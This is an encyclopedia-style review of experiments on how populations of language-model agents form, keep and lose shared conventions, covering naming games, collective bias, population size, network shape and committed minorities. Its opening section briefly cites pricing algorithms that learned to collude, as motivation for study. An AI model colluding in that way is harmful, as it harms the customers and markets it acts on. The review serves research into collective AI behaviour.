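# Norm emergence and drift in simulated populations of language-model agents

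## What counts as a norm among language-model agents

Research on norms in simulated populations studies how groups of language-model agents come to share ways of behaving, and how those ways spread, change and break down. A language model is a program that continues text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program gives it a role, a record of past events and a set of allowed actions, and repeatedly calls it to choose what to do. Since 2023, researchers have placed groups of these agents in coordination games, resource dilemmas, chains of retelling and simulated towns, and tracked their behavior over many rounds.

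Some of these researchers use the agents as stand-ins for people. Others study the populations for their own sake, because AI systems already interact outside the laboratory. Anagnou and Salge (*In Search of Machine Normativity*, 2026) cite pricing algorithms that learned to collude and trading algorithms that researchers have linked to flash crashes. They argue that nobody can infer such group behaviour by examining the members individually.

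In this literature, "norm" can mean a letter of the alphabet that every agent ends up choosing, a habit of giving to others, or a hashtag that agents start to use in a simulated bar. These norms persist for different reasons, so different changes would make them fail.

### One turn of an agent

In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into the model and a piece of ordinary code that they call the harness. The harness writes the prompt (the text that goes into the model), keeps track of the state of the game and processes the answer. The model's weights, the numerical parameters that its developers set in training, stay fixed throughout. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* that a model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters.

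*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) documents one case in detail. Its agents play the naming game, in which two randomly paired members of a population each pick a name from a list. Each turn starts with a three-part prompt. The first part tells the agent that both players gain 100 points if their choices match and lose 50 if they differ, and that each player should maximise its own total. The second part lists up to five of the agent's most recent interactions, with both players' choices and the payoff. It also includes the running score, because language models were unreliable at arithmetic. The third part tells the agent to give its choice before its reason, so that any reasoning it writes out cannot influence the choice.

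The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds against a single "Player 2", although the partner changes from one interaction to the next. It doesn't mention a population or offer any reward for agreement across the group.

The model uses this text to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the harness draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the harness almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks others more often. Ashery and colleagues set the temperature at 0.5 and limited the draw to the ten most likely tokens. Two agents with identical prompts can therefore answer differently, which causes much of the variation in a population of identical models. Random pairing adds more variation because it soon gives agents different histories.

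The history in an agent's prompt strongly affects which name it chooses. With two names available, Q and M, and an empty history, Meta's Llama 3.1 model picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. It picked M 95.1% of the time after one line recording that the agent had played Q and its partner M, and 0.3% of the time after one line recording that both had played Q. The model supplies a fixed function *p*(M | *h*), the probability of choosing M given the history *h*. This function does not change during a run or between runs, so the probability changes only when *h* does.

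So anything that a group of such agents "remembers" is stored as text. A population of 24 agents with five lines of history each has a collective memory of 120 lines, and every new interaction pushes an old line out. A convention lasts because new lines resemble the ones they replace. If a researcher deleted all the histories, every agent would go back to choosing at random. Other experiments give agents diaries, message boards or advice from predecessors, which extend the memory but still store it as text.

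The weights contribute leanings from training. When Ashery and colleagues let another Llama model choose from the whole alphabet, agents with no history overwhelmingly picked A, and the populations converged on A. In a homogeneous population, all agents run on the same model and so start with the same leaning. They can appear to have reached an agreement when each would have done the same thing alone.

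### Conventions, social norms and cultural traits

A convention is a behaviour that people or agents follow because others do, when another would have worked as well. Driving on the right is the usual example. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 analysis of convention as arguably still the received view. The paper uses greetings as its classic case. People can shake hands, bow or kiss on the cheek, and any of these works once a group has settled on it.

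Lewis started from coordination problems. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to have dinner together and can go to either of two restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they go to the same one, whichever it is, and 0 otherwise. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, because neither person gains by switching alone. On Lewis's definition, a regularity in such a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to, when all have roughly the same preferences, and when each prefers general conformity provided that nearly all the others conform. There must also be an alternative that everyone would have preferred to follow if nearly all the others had followed it. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

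Taken literally, Lewis's definition rules out the naming game, because an agent whose prompt mentions only Player 2 has no basis for expectations about a population, let alone for common knowledge. But philosophers had already objected that Lewis requires too much understanding. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is surely still conventional, because a different history would have given them a different one. Ashery and colleagues use a similar, less demanding definition, in which conventions are unwritten, arbitrary patterns of behaviour that a group shares.

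Arbitrariness can come in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cailin O'Connor measures it by how likely each solution was to emerge, and expects almost everything to be at least a little conventional. This fits language models well. If a population could easily have settled on either Q or M, its outcome is more conventional than if its members were all going to say A anyway.

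A social norm is a shared behaviour that persists because of how members of the group react to conformity and violation. Under a norm of equal sharing, for example, someone who would like a bigger slice of cake still cuts it evenly, even with nobody watching. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses this example in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*. On her account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it, perhaps under threat of a sanction.

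A social norm differs from a convention in that people are tempted to defect from it. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect; a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. But someone who follows a norm of cooperation prefers cooperating with a cooperator to cheating one, and still prefers to defect against a defector. Two such players face a coordination problem with two equilibria, joint cooperation and joint defection, and they stop cooperating if they no longer expect each other to cooperate. Social norms are conditional on what other people do in a way that moral norms are not. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, gives the example that "nobody else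 pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, whereas "everyone else did it" does not excuse an atrocity.

The boundary between conventions and norms is not sharp. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one goes against what other people expect and invites reproach. For example, a driver on the wrong side of the road risks a collision and also angers other drivers.

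A cultural trait is any behaviour or content that passes from one individual to another by social learning. Acerbi and Mesoudi, in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, give names, fairy tales, ways to tie a knot and lasagne recipes as examples. A trait needs no agreement or enforcement. A cook can learn a lasagne recipe from a neighbour, alter it and pass it on, even if nobody cares whether the next cook makes it the same way. Some of the content that language-model agents pass on is like this, and its survival is weak evidence of whether a burdensome rule would survive too.

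### Emergence, drift and overturning

Emergence is the process by which a group without a shared behaviour comes to have one. Older research on artificial agents usually treated a norm as having emerged once a preset share of the population had adopted it. Anagnou and Salge report that this share ranged from 35 to 100 per cent, so two studies can both report emergence and mean quite different things by it. The source of a norm also matters, and *Social norm change* summarises Baronchelli's distinction between norms that come from a formal authority, from an informal one, or from the bottom up. An operator who writes a rule into every agent's prompt is acting as a formal authority, so the agents' compliance is not evidence of emergence.

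Transmission is the passing of a behaviour or content from one agent to another, including to agents that joined after it first appeared. Transmission can occur even if the group never becomes uniform.

Drift is gradual change that nobody decided on. In a narrower technical sense, which *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* attributes to Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, it is change by chance. They modelled cultural change on genetics, with each new individual learning from a random sample of the previous generation, so a trait can become common or vanish by chance. The broader sense also includes steady pulls in one direction, and training gives language models many of these. Chance and built-in leanings are worth separating where an experiment allows it. Repeated runs should end in different places if the cause is chance, and in the same place if it is a built-in leaning.

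Decay is drift that ends in the loss of the norm or trait. Margaret Gilbert, arguing against Lewis, gives the example of a fading custom in a social circle that still regards thank-you notes as the thing to do after a dinner party, although few members still send them. In deliberate overturning, somebody tries to replace the norm. In experiments, this is usually done by planted agents that stick to an alternative whatever happens. A convention that lasts a long time when left alone may still give way to such agents, so testing one kind of stability does not establish the other.

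### Three tests of behaviour

Bicchieri's conditions are about beliefs and preferences. These are hard to establish in people, and it is unclear what would count as a language model having them. Anagnou and Salge therefore borrow an approach from research on animals and define norms by what groups do. They argue that researchers who use a definition requiring a human-like psychology can find only the norms that such a psychology produces.

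Their definition of a norm has three elements. A community's behaviour must show a regularity. The community must maintain that regularity socially, which requires that agents can affect one another, have something at stake, and can raise or lower one another's stakes by reward or punishment. The regularity must also be one of several that similar communities could have reached. An agent has a stake in something, in the behavioural sense used here, if a threat to it changes what the agent does, whether or not the agent cares about it in any richer sense.

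Each element comes with a test:

| Test | What the researcher does | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Check whether behaviour becomes more uniform across the group | There is nothing to explain |
| Social maintenance | Remove the agents' means of affecting one another's stakes and see whether the uniformity disappears | If it persists, the group is not currently maintaining it |
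| Multiple equilibria | Run the system many times under similar conditions and see whether it settles on different outcomes | The structure of the interaction dictates the outcome |

When animals in a dry landscape all drink at the only water source, their behavior passes the regularity test but fails the maintenance test, because they would keep drinking there even if none of them could reward or punish another.

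The multiple-equilibria test rules out a harder case, the speed race in high-frequency trading. Trading firms compete to react to price changes milliseconds before their rivals, because the fastest firm takes the profit. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The pressure is entirely social, since a firm without competitors would have no reason to spend money on speed. Yet the race has only one possible result, the highest speed that technology allows. A market of slow traders would last only until one firm bought a faster line, because the others have no way to punish it. The race disappears if the market's design changes, for instance if orders are processed in frequent batches.

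When people choose which side of the road to drive on, each person's behaviour depends on everyone else's, as in the speed race. But left and right both work, and countries with different histories have ended up on different sides. Anagnou and Salge count the side of the road as a norm and the speed race as "social scaffolding", their term for a socially driven regularity with a single outcome.

The maintenance test has an exception for norms that outlast their enforcement. People who have internalised a rule go on following it when nobody is watching. A regularity that persists after the researcher removes the means of enforcement therefore still counts as a norm, provided that the same community maintained it earlier. If the community never did, the regularity may come from the environment, or the agents may be reproducing a human habit from their training data. Anagnou and Salge call this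 last possibility an emulated regularity. Their example is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which models often abandoned a correct answer after reading that several other participants had all given the same wrong one. The "participants" were lines of text that could not respond, so no group maintained the conformity.

The exception must be applied carefully to agents with a written memory. Suppose a researcher stops all rewards for matching. An agent with a five-line history still has old rewards in its prompt for the next five interactions, and it may carry on as before only because of them. Even after that, its prompt records what other agents did while the old rewards still influenced them. Persistence over a few rounds could therefore be due to this lag in the prompt, so a much longer run is needed to show convincingly that a norm has outlived its enforcement.

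Bicchieri warned against purely behavioural definitions long before this work. She noted that people brush their teeth every morning and would do so whatever others did. The maintenance test can exclude this habit because it involves intervening rather than only observing. Her other example is harder to handle. The Ik, starving hunter-gatherers studied by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. A norm of reciprocity shaped their lives, though hardly anyone could be seen following it. Agents that learned to avoid situations where a norm applies would likewise fail the regularity test, and the norm would go unnoticed.

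By these tests the naming game produces a norm, though Anagnou and Salge call the evidence for multiple equilibria weak because the models lean towards particular names. They use "norm" broadly enough to include what Lewis would call a convention, with the points for matching as the reward. They also stress that the experimenters supplied those points. An experiment of this design can show that agents sustain a norm when someone gives them a stake in it, but not which norms they would form without one. Most published studies were not designed to run the maintenance and multiple-equilibria tests. Anagnou and Salge also warn that agents may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to do better, then carry on as before, so researchers who run these tests should measure what agents do and disregard what they say about it.

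### Why persistence matters

Established norms are often slow to change. In the model in *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences*, a behaviour that most of the population has adopted can last for an extremely long time, even after it stops serving any purpose. Ehrlich and Levin, in *The Evolution of Norms*, describe this as a "stickiness" that slows both harmful and beneficial changes. People are used to this inertia at a human pace, but digital populations could go through a great many interactions in a single day, so norms that protect slower humans might be tested much sooner than their history among people would suggest.

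## Coordination games: how a shared convention forms

The naming game tests whether a group can agree on something arbitrary without a leader, a vote or any view of the whole group. It goes back to work by Luc Steels in 1995, and later researchers reduced it to a few rules that a computer can apply to thousands of simulated individuals. These individuals don't use language models, so the classical game provides a baseline for how quickly simple rules alone produce agreement.

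### The classical game

*The emergence of consensus* (Baronchelli, 2018) sets out the standard rules. Each individual keeps a list of names for the same object, and all the lists start empty. At each step, the program randomly picks one individual as the speaker and another as the hearer. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that name, both delete all their other names. Otherwise, the hearer adds it to its list.

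Suppose the speaker's list is {bim, tov} and the hearer's is {tov, kel}. If the speaker says "tov", both keep only "tov". If the speaker says "bim", the hearer's list grows to {tov, kel, bim} and the speaker's list doesn't change.

Individuals invent many names early in a run. As these names spread, the lists grow longer and most meetings still fail. Eventually one name becomes common enough that meetings often succeed, and each success removes some competing names from the lists. Baronchelli contrasts this with a model in which one individual copies another. In that model, the alternatives disappear one by one, and an option held by *i* of *N* individuals wins with probability *i*/*N*. In the naming game, an individual needs at least two interactions to switch names, and a freely mixing population reaches agreement in a sharp transition.

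Researchers usually measure time in population rounds. In a population of *N*, one round is *N* pairwise interactions, so each individual takes part in two per round on average. According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the number of interactions needed for consensus grows as *N*^(3/2) when any two individuals can interact. The number of rounds therefore grows as the square root of *N*, so a population 100 times larger needs about ten times as many rounds.

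### The game with people

Centola and Baronchelli (2015) ran the game as a laboratory experiment in *The spontaneous emergence of conventions*. Both partners in a pair saw a picture of a human face and gave it a name. They earned money if the names matched and paid a penalty if they didn't (*the name game*, The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2015). Centola and Baronchelli noted that earlier experiments had all presupposed some kind of institution, such as a reward for agreement across the whole group, coordinated leadership or information about everyone else's choices. In their own experiment, people only tried to match their current partner. The Durango Herald reported that no previous experiment had observed such spontaneous agreement in a population of almost 100.

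People formed a global convention when they mixed freely, according to the summary in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026). They did not form one when they had fixed neighbours along a one-dimensional lattice, or when each person had four contacts in a random network.

### The game with language-model agents

Ashery and colleagues used a version close to the human one. Both agents choose at the same time, so there is no speaker or hearer, and they choose from a fixed list instead of inventing names. The standard population has 24 agents, ten single-letter names and a memory of five interactions per agent. Each agent gains 100 points for a match and loses 50 for a mismatch, and the prompt doesn't mention a population. The harness shuffles the list of names for every agent at every interaction.

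With these payoffs, an agent needs to match its partner more than a third of the time to gain points on average. Two agents choosing at random from ten names match one time in ten, so each loses an average of 35 points per interaction. An agent can therefore gain a lot by learning what others are likely to say, but its only evidence is its last five interactions.

Ashery and colleagues tested populations in which every agent ran the same model, using Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 from Meta and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. All the populations formed group-wide conventions. Several names were about equally popular at first, and then one rapidly took over. Populations of every model except Llama 2, the oldest and weakest, had a shared convention by population round 15. For 24 agents, that is 360 interactions, or about 30 choices per agent.

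The populations reached consensus even though the agents did not always understand the game well. In a separate comprehension test, Ashery and colleagues asked the models about the rules, the order of past moves and the scores. Accuracy was nearly always above 80%, but Llama 2 did relatively badly at counting how often it had played a name and sometimes confused the two players. Agents also occasionally accepted a loss to reduce their partner's score, although the prompt described the game as a partnership.

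Larger populations, of up to 200 agents, also reached consensus, in a similar number of population rounds, and so did populations choosing from a longer list of 26 names. The square-root slowdown of the classical game did not appear, perhaps because the agents chose from a fixed list. In the classical game, a larger population invents more names and then has to eliminate them.

When Ashery and colleagues gave the classical model the same limited list of names, its success curve tracked those of the language-model populations. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) instead used the unmodified classical game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions. Every language model that converged was faster. The fastest needed about one twenty-eighth as many interactions and the slowest, Qwen2.5-7B, about half as many. This speed advantage may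 partly reflect how many names a population has to eliminate. Consensus is also not guaranteed for every model, since Qwen2.5-7B failed to converge in one of its three runs.

### How a collective bias arises

If all ten letters were equivalent, each would win about a tenth of the runs. Ashery and colleagues found that some letters won much more often than others, and that the favourites differed between models. List order can't be the cause, because the harness shuffled the list every time.

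Agents' initial preferences are a more plausible cause, and they explain why the populations offered the whole alphabet earlier always settled on A. But they can't explain every result. With the ten-letter list, which left out A, Llama 2 and Claude agents with no history showed no statistically detectable preference, yet their populations still favoured particular letters. This is a collective bias, in which the group settles on one option more often than its members' initial preferences predict.

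To find the source, Ashery and colleagues reduced the game to two names, Q and M, and recorded a Llama 3.1 agent's choices in its first three interactions. With an empty history, the agent has no detectable preference and picks M with probability 0.508.

By the second interaction the agent has one line of history, which can take four forms. If it matched its partner, it nearly always repeats the name. If it failed, it nearly always switches to the name its partner played. The probability of M is 0.951 after playing Q against M, 0.005 after playing M against Q, 0.003 after a match on Q and 0.990 after a match on M. Because the first choices were close to even, the four histories are about equally likely, and the average is

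(0.951 + 0.005 + 0.003 + 0.990) / 4 = 0.487.

This too is statistically indistinguishable from one half. If anything, the agents lean slightly towards Q at this point.

At the third interaction, the average over the eight most likely histories jumps to 0.563. Comparing each history with its mirror image, the same history with Q and M swapped, shows why. An agent that treated the names as interchangeable labels would respond to both in the same way. In the table, X is the name the agent's most recent partner played.

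| What the agent remembers | Chance of playing X if X is M | Chance of playing X if X is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Failed against the other name, then failed against X | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| Matched on the other name, then failed against X | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Failed against X, then matched on X | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Matched on X twice | 0.999 | 0.989 |

The first row accounts for nearly four fifths of the lean towards M. An agent in this position has failed twice, the second time after switching to the name its first partner played. One partner has played each name, so the agent's history gives little guidance. The agent follows its latest partner 85% of the time if that partner played M, but only 45% of the time if that partner played Q. In the last two rows, where the evidence is clearer, agents treat the two names almost equally.

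The imbalance then reinforces itself. As more agents play M, those who play it match more often, and their histories fill with successes on M. The calculation probably understates the effect, because in a real run some partners have already played more than three times and lean further towards M.

The bias is present in the model's responses to mixed histories before any agents interact, but a test with an empty history doesn't elicit those responses. Interaction produces the histories that reveal the bias and then amplifies it. A researcher could detect the same bias in a single agent by showing it the right pairs of histories.

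Ashery and colleagues also looked for the imbalance in a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. For names, they used two random six-character strings, selected so that the model had no initial preference between them. A strong bias appeared by the second interaction, so instruction tuning cannot be its only source. Biased consensus also appeared under two rewritten prompts and when random strings replaced letters. Random strings make it less likely that the models were repeating a memorized result, although critics still dispute how much training data explains the results of such experiments.

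### What changes with group size

A population of 24 is small, but calling a language model for every choice takes a lot of computation in large populations. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) avoided this in a follow-up from the same research group, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, by calling the model only once for each possible history. With two names, each line of history has four possible forms, so an agent that remembers up to five lines can have only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different histories. For each history, they recorded the scores the model assigned to the two names before any random draw, then converted the scores to probabilities with a standard formula. The resulting table, which they call a policy, gives the probability of each choice after every possible history, so a simulation can draw choices from it without calling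 the model again.

The table for Microsoft's Phi-4 was checked against 1,000 actual answers for each of 64 histories. Four of the 64 differed at the 5% significance level, about as many as chance alone would produce, and none of these differences reversed the model's preference. Simulated populations also closely matched populations of live models in the three cases compared.

Flint and colleagues extracted policies from Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1. Instead of letters, they used eleven word pairs from a benchmark of social stereotypes, such as man/woman, old/young and American/Mexican. They ran each population of 24 agents a thousand times and found that interaction could strengthen a preference that individual agents already had, create a collective preference where individuals had none, or reverse the individual preference. Llama 3.1 agents with no history preferred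 "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". The direction also depended on the model. For her/his, QwQ and Phi-4 populations converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his", although the four models had nearly identical preferences at the start.

As populations grew, the favoured word won a larger share of runs. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 62.6% of runs at the smallest of four population sizes, and in 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% of runs at successively larger sizes. Beyond a certain size, every run that reached consensus settled on the same word. This threshold was only two agents for Llama with short/tall, but around 10,000 for QwQ with Black/White.

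The Q and M figures illustrate why. After two interactions, agents lean towards M by 6.3 percentage points. If 24 agents choose independently, the share choosing M typically varies by about 10 points through chance alone, so a lucky start for Q can easily outweigh the lean. With 10,000 agents, the lean is the same but the typical variation is half a point, so M is ahead in practically every run.

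### The equation for a very large population

Flint and colleagues describe the limit of an infinitely large population with what physicists call a mean-field equation. It replaces individual agents with the fraction of the population that has each possible history. Let *x*ₖ be the fraction with history *k*. Then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The left side is the rate at which the fraction of agents with history *k* changes. The term −*x*ₖ removes these agents as they interact, because each interaction adds a line to their history. The double sum adds the agents who have history *k* after interacting. A random meeting pairs an agent with history *i* and a partner with history *j* with probability *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability, taken directly from the policy table, that the first agent then has history *k*. Agents whose history doesn't change, such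 as those adding another match on M to five matches on M, are removed and added back in the same step.

With a memory of a single line, the equation is simple enough to solve by hand. Let *m* be the share of choices that are M. The latest interaction was then a match on M with probability *m*², a match on Q with probability (1 − *m*)², and each kind of mismatch with probability *m*(1 − *m*). Using the Llama 3.1 probabilities for the second interaction, the next share of M is

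0.990*m*² + (0.951 + 0.005)*m*(1 − *m*) + 0.003(1 − *m*)².

Starting from one half, the formula gives 0.487, as before. Applied repeatedly, it slowly lowers *m* to about 0.06, so Q would become the convention. In the experiment, where agents had five lines of memory, populations favoured M. The calculation for one line of memory is a simplification, because it assumes the agent's response to that line stays the same as the game goes on. But it suggests that changing only the length of memory could change which convention a model's populations prefer.

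In the full equation, a population stops changing when the two sides balance. Complete agreement on either word is one such state. Flint and colleagues tested whether each of these agreements is stable, meaning that a few deviations die out instead of growing. For Llama with the word pair straight/gay, only agreement on "gay" is stable. With GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word is stable for all eleven pairs.

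A large population always settles on the same word, even though both words are stable outcomes, because every agent starts with an empty history and the equation contains no chance. The population can therefore follow only one path from its starting point. All the starting points that lead to a given word form its basin of attraction, and the empty-history population lies in the basin of the favoured word. Small populations are less predictable because chance can move them into the other basin early on.

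Large Llama populations choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more", never settled on one word. For "less" and "more", according to the analysis, agreement on either word is unstable, so the population drifts away from consensus even if it gets close.

### Whether the outcome still depends on history

The 24-agent populations of Ashery and colleagues pass the multiple-equilibria test, though only weakly, but populations above the size threshold of Flint and colleagues fail it. Agents in these larger populations still influence one another, but repeating the experiment would produce the same word. Anagnou and Salge therefore count these outcomes as social scaffolding, along with the speed race between trading firms. They do not count a second convention as an alternative if it would be stable but no population reaches it from similar starting conditions.

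This classification seems right for the experiment as designed, though a lot depends on what counts as "similar conditions". In these simulations every agent starts with a blank memory. Agents in practical use may start with records of earlier work, and two large populations with different records could settle on different words wherever both words are stable. Their conventions would then depend on the history they brought with them rather than on luck in the first few rounds. Other experiments address whether an established alternative can survive opposition from committed agents, or even survive undisturbed.

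Small experiments can therefore mislead. A model that settles on the same word every time in a large population could settle on either word in runs of 24 agents, so someone who ran only the small experiment might conclude that the model has no fixed preference. Flint and colleagues argue that current tests may miss risks that arise only at particular population sizes.

### When agents have fixed neighbours

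In all the language-model experiments so far, any agent could meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) instead gave each agent three fixed neighbours. They completed 432 runs, each with 16 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, across eight networks and memory lengths of two, five or ten interactions. The agents chose among ten letters for the usual 100 and −50 points. In 2,000 trials with no history, Gemini showed no detectable preference for any letter.

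Within about 200 meetings, the typical run was down to three or fewer competing letters, but only a minority of runs reached a single global convention in the first 400. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call each meeting a round, so for 16 agents these 400 rounds equal 25 population rounds. Most of the 2025 populations converged within 15 population rounds, so the length of the window does not explain the difference.

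Fixed neighbours are a better explanation. An agent that keeps meeting the same three partners can match them nearly every time while agents elsewhere settle on a different letter. It has no reason to switch, because it gets points only for matching its neighbours. In a freely mixing population, it would soon meet an agent that uses the other letter. The classical game behaves similarly on a grid, where Baronchelli shows that compact patches of agreement form.

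The shape of the network also mattered. Four of the eight networks, which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call "centralised", had tight clusters or long paths between agents. More competing letters stayed in use in these networks than in the four "decentralised" ones, which had short paths and little clustering. Within a network, agents that bridged different parts matched their partners less often than other agents did, while agents in tight clusters matched more often.

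Longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of network, but it slowed settling in decentralised networks and sped it up in centralised ones. A population settles when the number of letters in use stops falling. Increasing memory from two to ten raised the time to settle from 419 meetings to 615 in decentralised networks and cut it from 926 to 190 in centralised ones. The fast centralised populations had mostly settled without agreeing on one letter. A long memory gives an agent in a cluster repeated evidence for the local letter, whereas an agent with more varied contacts accumulates evidence that conflicts or is out of date.

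Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's study also differed from the 2025 experiment in other ways, including the model, the prompt and the measure of agreement. They counted every letter that appeared in a window of 20 meetings, so one stray choice is enough to make one convention count as two. A population can therefore look fragmented while nearly all its meetings succeed. In decentralised networks with a memory of two, 99.6% of meetings succeeded at the end of the run. The study had no freely mixing group of Gemini agents for comparison.

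Passaro and colleagues made that comparison using the policies from Flint and colleagues, in simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents choosing between two words. They defined consensus as success in more than 98% of recent interactions, and allowed up to 100,000 population rounds. Of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, 42 reached consensus in every run on every network tested. Sparse networks mostly slowed consensus. With QwQ, random networks in which each agent had four neighbours took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as free mixing, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours, no pair took more than 1.8 times as long. GPT-4o and Phi-4 followed the same pattern, but Llama often did not.

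Passaro and colleagues also tested directly whether lasting neighbourhoods slow consensus. They reshuffled all the links before every interaction but kept each agent's number of links the same. Consensus typically came 14% sooner, and 45% sooner in the ten slowest cases, so stable local groups do delay global agreement. These results make it likely that some of the fragmented runs from June 2026 would have reached one convention with more time, and the human groups with fixed neighbours might have too. They don't show whether the centralised networks would have, because random networks have few tight clusters and a population with two names has fewer ways to split than one with ten.

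Fixed neighbours can make agreement possible. Large Llama populations never agreed on whether to use "old" or "young" under free mixing, but all of them did when each agent had four fixed neighbours in a random network. When the researchers reshuffled the links before every interaction, the populations again failed to agree. Neighbours apparently have to agree among themselves before one word can spread to the rest of the population.

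In two cases, both with GPT-4o, the network also changed which word won. Under free mixing, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with larger populations. On random networks where each agent had four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. The outcome became more predictable as the population grew under both arrangements, but a different word won in each. The model and population size are therefore not enough to predict which convention will form in these populations.

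## Disruption experiments: when an established convention holds or gives way

Researchers test how hard a convention is to replace by starting a population in full agreement on one option and then adding agents that always choose another. These agents are called a committed minority, and the smallest share of them that converts the rest of the population is called the critical mass.

### Overturning a name

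Ashery and colleagues ran this test with the names Q and M. They filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one name, then made a committed group of agents play the other name in every interaction. Ordinary agents could not recognise the committed ones because the prompt described every partner as "Player 2".

Most populations had the usual 24 agents and five-interaction memory, but the Llama 3 populations had 48 agents and a three-interaction memory. A population of *N* agents counted as flipped when 95% of its last 3*N* interactions succeeded (the last 72 for 24 agents). For three of the models, the critical mass was the smallest minority that flipped the population within 30 population rounds. For Llama 3, Ashery and colleagues first found the smallest minority that could overturn the weaker name, then allowed the same amount of time for overturning the stronger one. For all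 four models, the stronger name is M, which populations with no history settle on more often.

| Model | Agents in total | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

At 67%, the "minority" is two thirds of the population. When there were too few committed agents, both names stayed in use.

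These figures are rough because each rests on ten runs, or three for Llama 3, and adding or removing one committed agent in a group of 24 changes the share by about four percentage points. The 95% criterion is also weak for very small minorities. A single committed agent among 48 takes part in only one interaction in 24, so about 96% of interactions would succeed even if nobody else switched. Ashery and colleagues also tracked how often agents produced the alternative name, which is better evidence for the 2% figure.

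How often populations settle on a name is a poor predictor of how hard that name is to overturn. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 populations with no history both settled on M in all 40 runs, yet overturning M took committed agents making up 12.5% of one population and 42% of the other. The difference in memory length may explain part of this gap. Claude populations chose M in 26 of 40 runs, but five committed agents could overturn either name.

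The Llama 3 population looked more settled than the Llama 3.1 population but was easier to disturb. Once Llama 3 agents agreed on M, they never tried anything else, whereas Llama 3.1 agents occasionally strayed from their convention and came back. But when the researchers added one agent committed to Q, some Llama 3 agents briefly had memories containing only matches on Q.

### A consensus that dissolves without opposition

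The zero in the table comes from Llama 3.1 populations that started in full agreement on Q and immediately moved to M without any committed agents. In the same stability test, populations of the other three models kept whichever name they started with.

Ashery and colleagues nevertheless write that once a convention emerges spontaneously, "the population adheres to it indefinitely". The two statements are compatible if this one covers only spontaneous conventions, because the researchers had written the agreement on Q into the agents' memories, and no Llama 3.1 population had reached it unaided. But the stability test consisted of three to ten runs per model, all of limited length, which is not enough to support "indefinitely".

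Llama 3.1's uneven responses to Q and M suggest why Q fails. After two matches on the same name, agents stray from Q about ten times as often as from M. In a population of 24, a stray M would appear about every two population rounds under a Q consensus, and a stray Q about every twenty under an M consensus. Agents are also more likely to switch after failing to match a stray M than after failing to match a stray Q. These rates are only an illustration because they come from two-line histories, while agents in the stability test remembered five interactions. In general, a consensus is unstable if each stray choice leads, on average, to more than one further stray choice.

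Passaro and colleagues found the same thing in simulated populations of 10,000 agents. Llama populations that started in agreement on "her" or "short" abandoned those words without any committed agents. The researchers count 15 such conditions, but these are the same two words on different networks and with different placements of the committed agents. The populations abandoned both words on every network, but under free mixing they abandoned only "short".

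### The human benchmark

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with almost the same design on people, described in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30, which played the face-naming game from Centola and Baronchelli's earlier experiment. Once a group had a shared name, the researchers added confederates who always used a new one.

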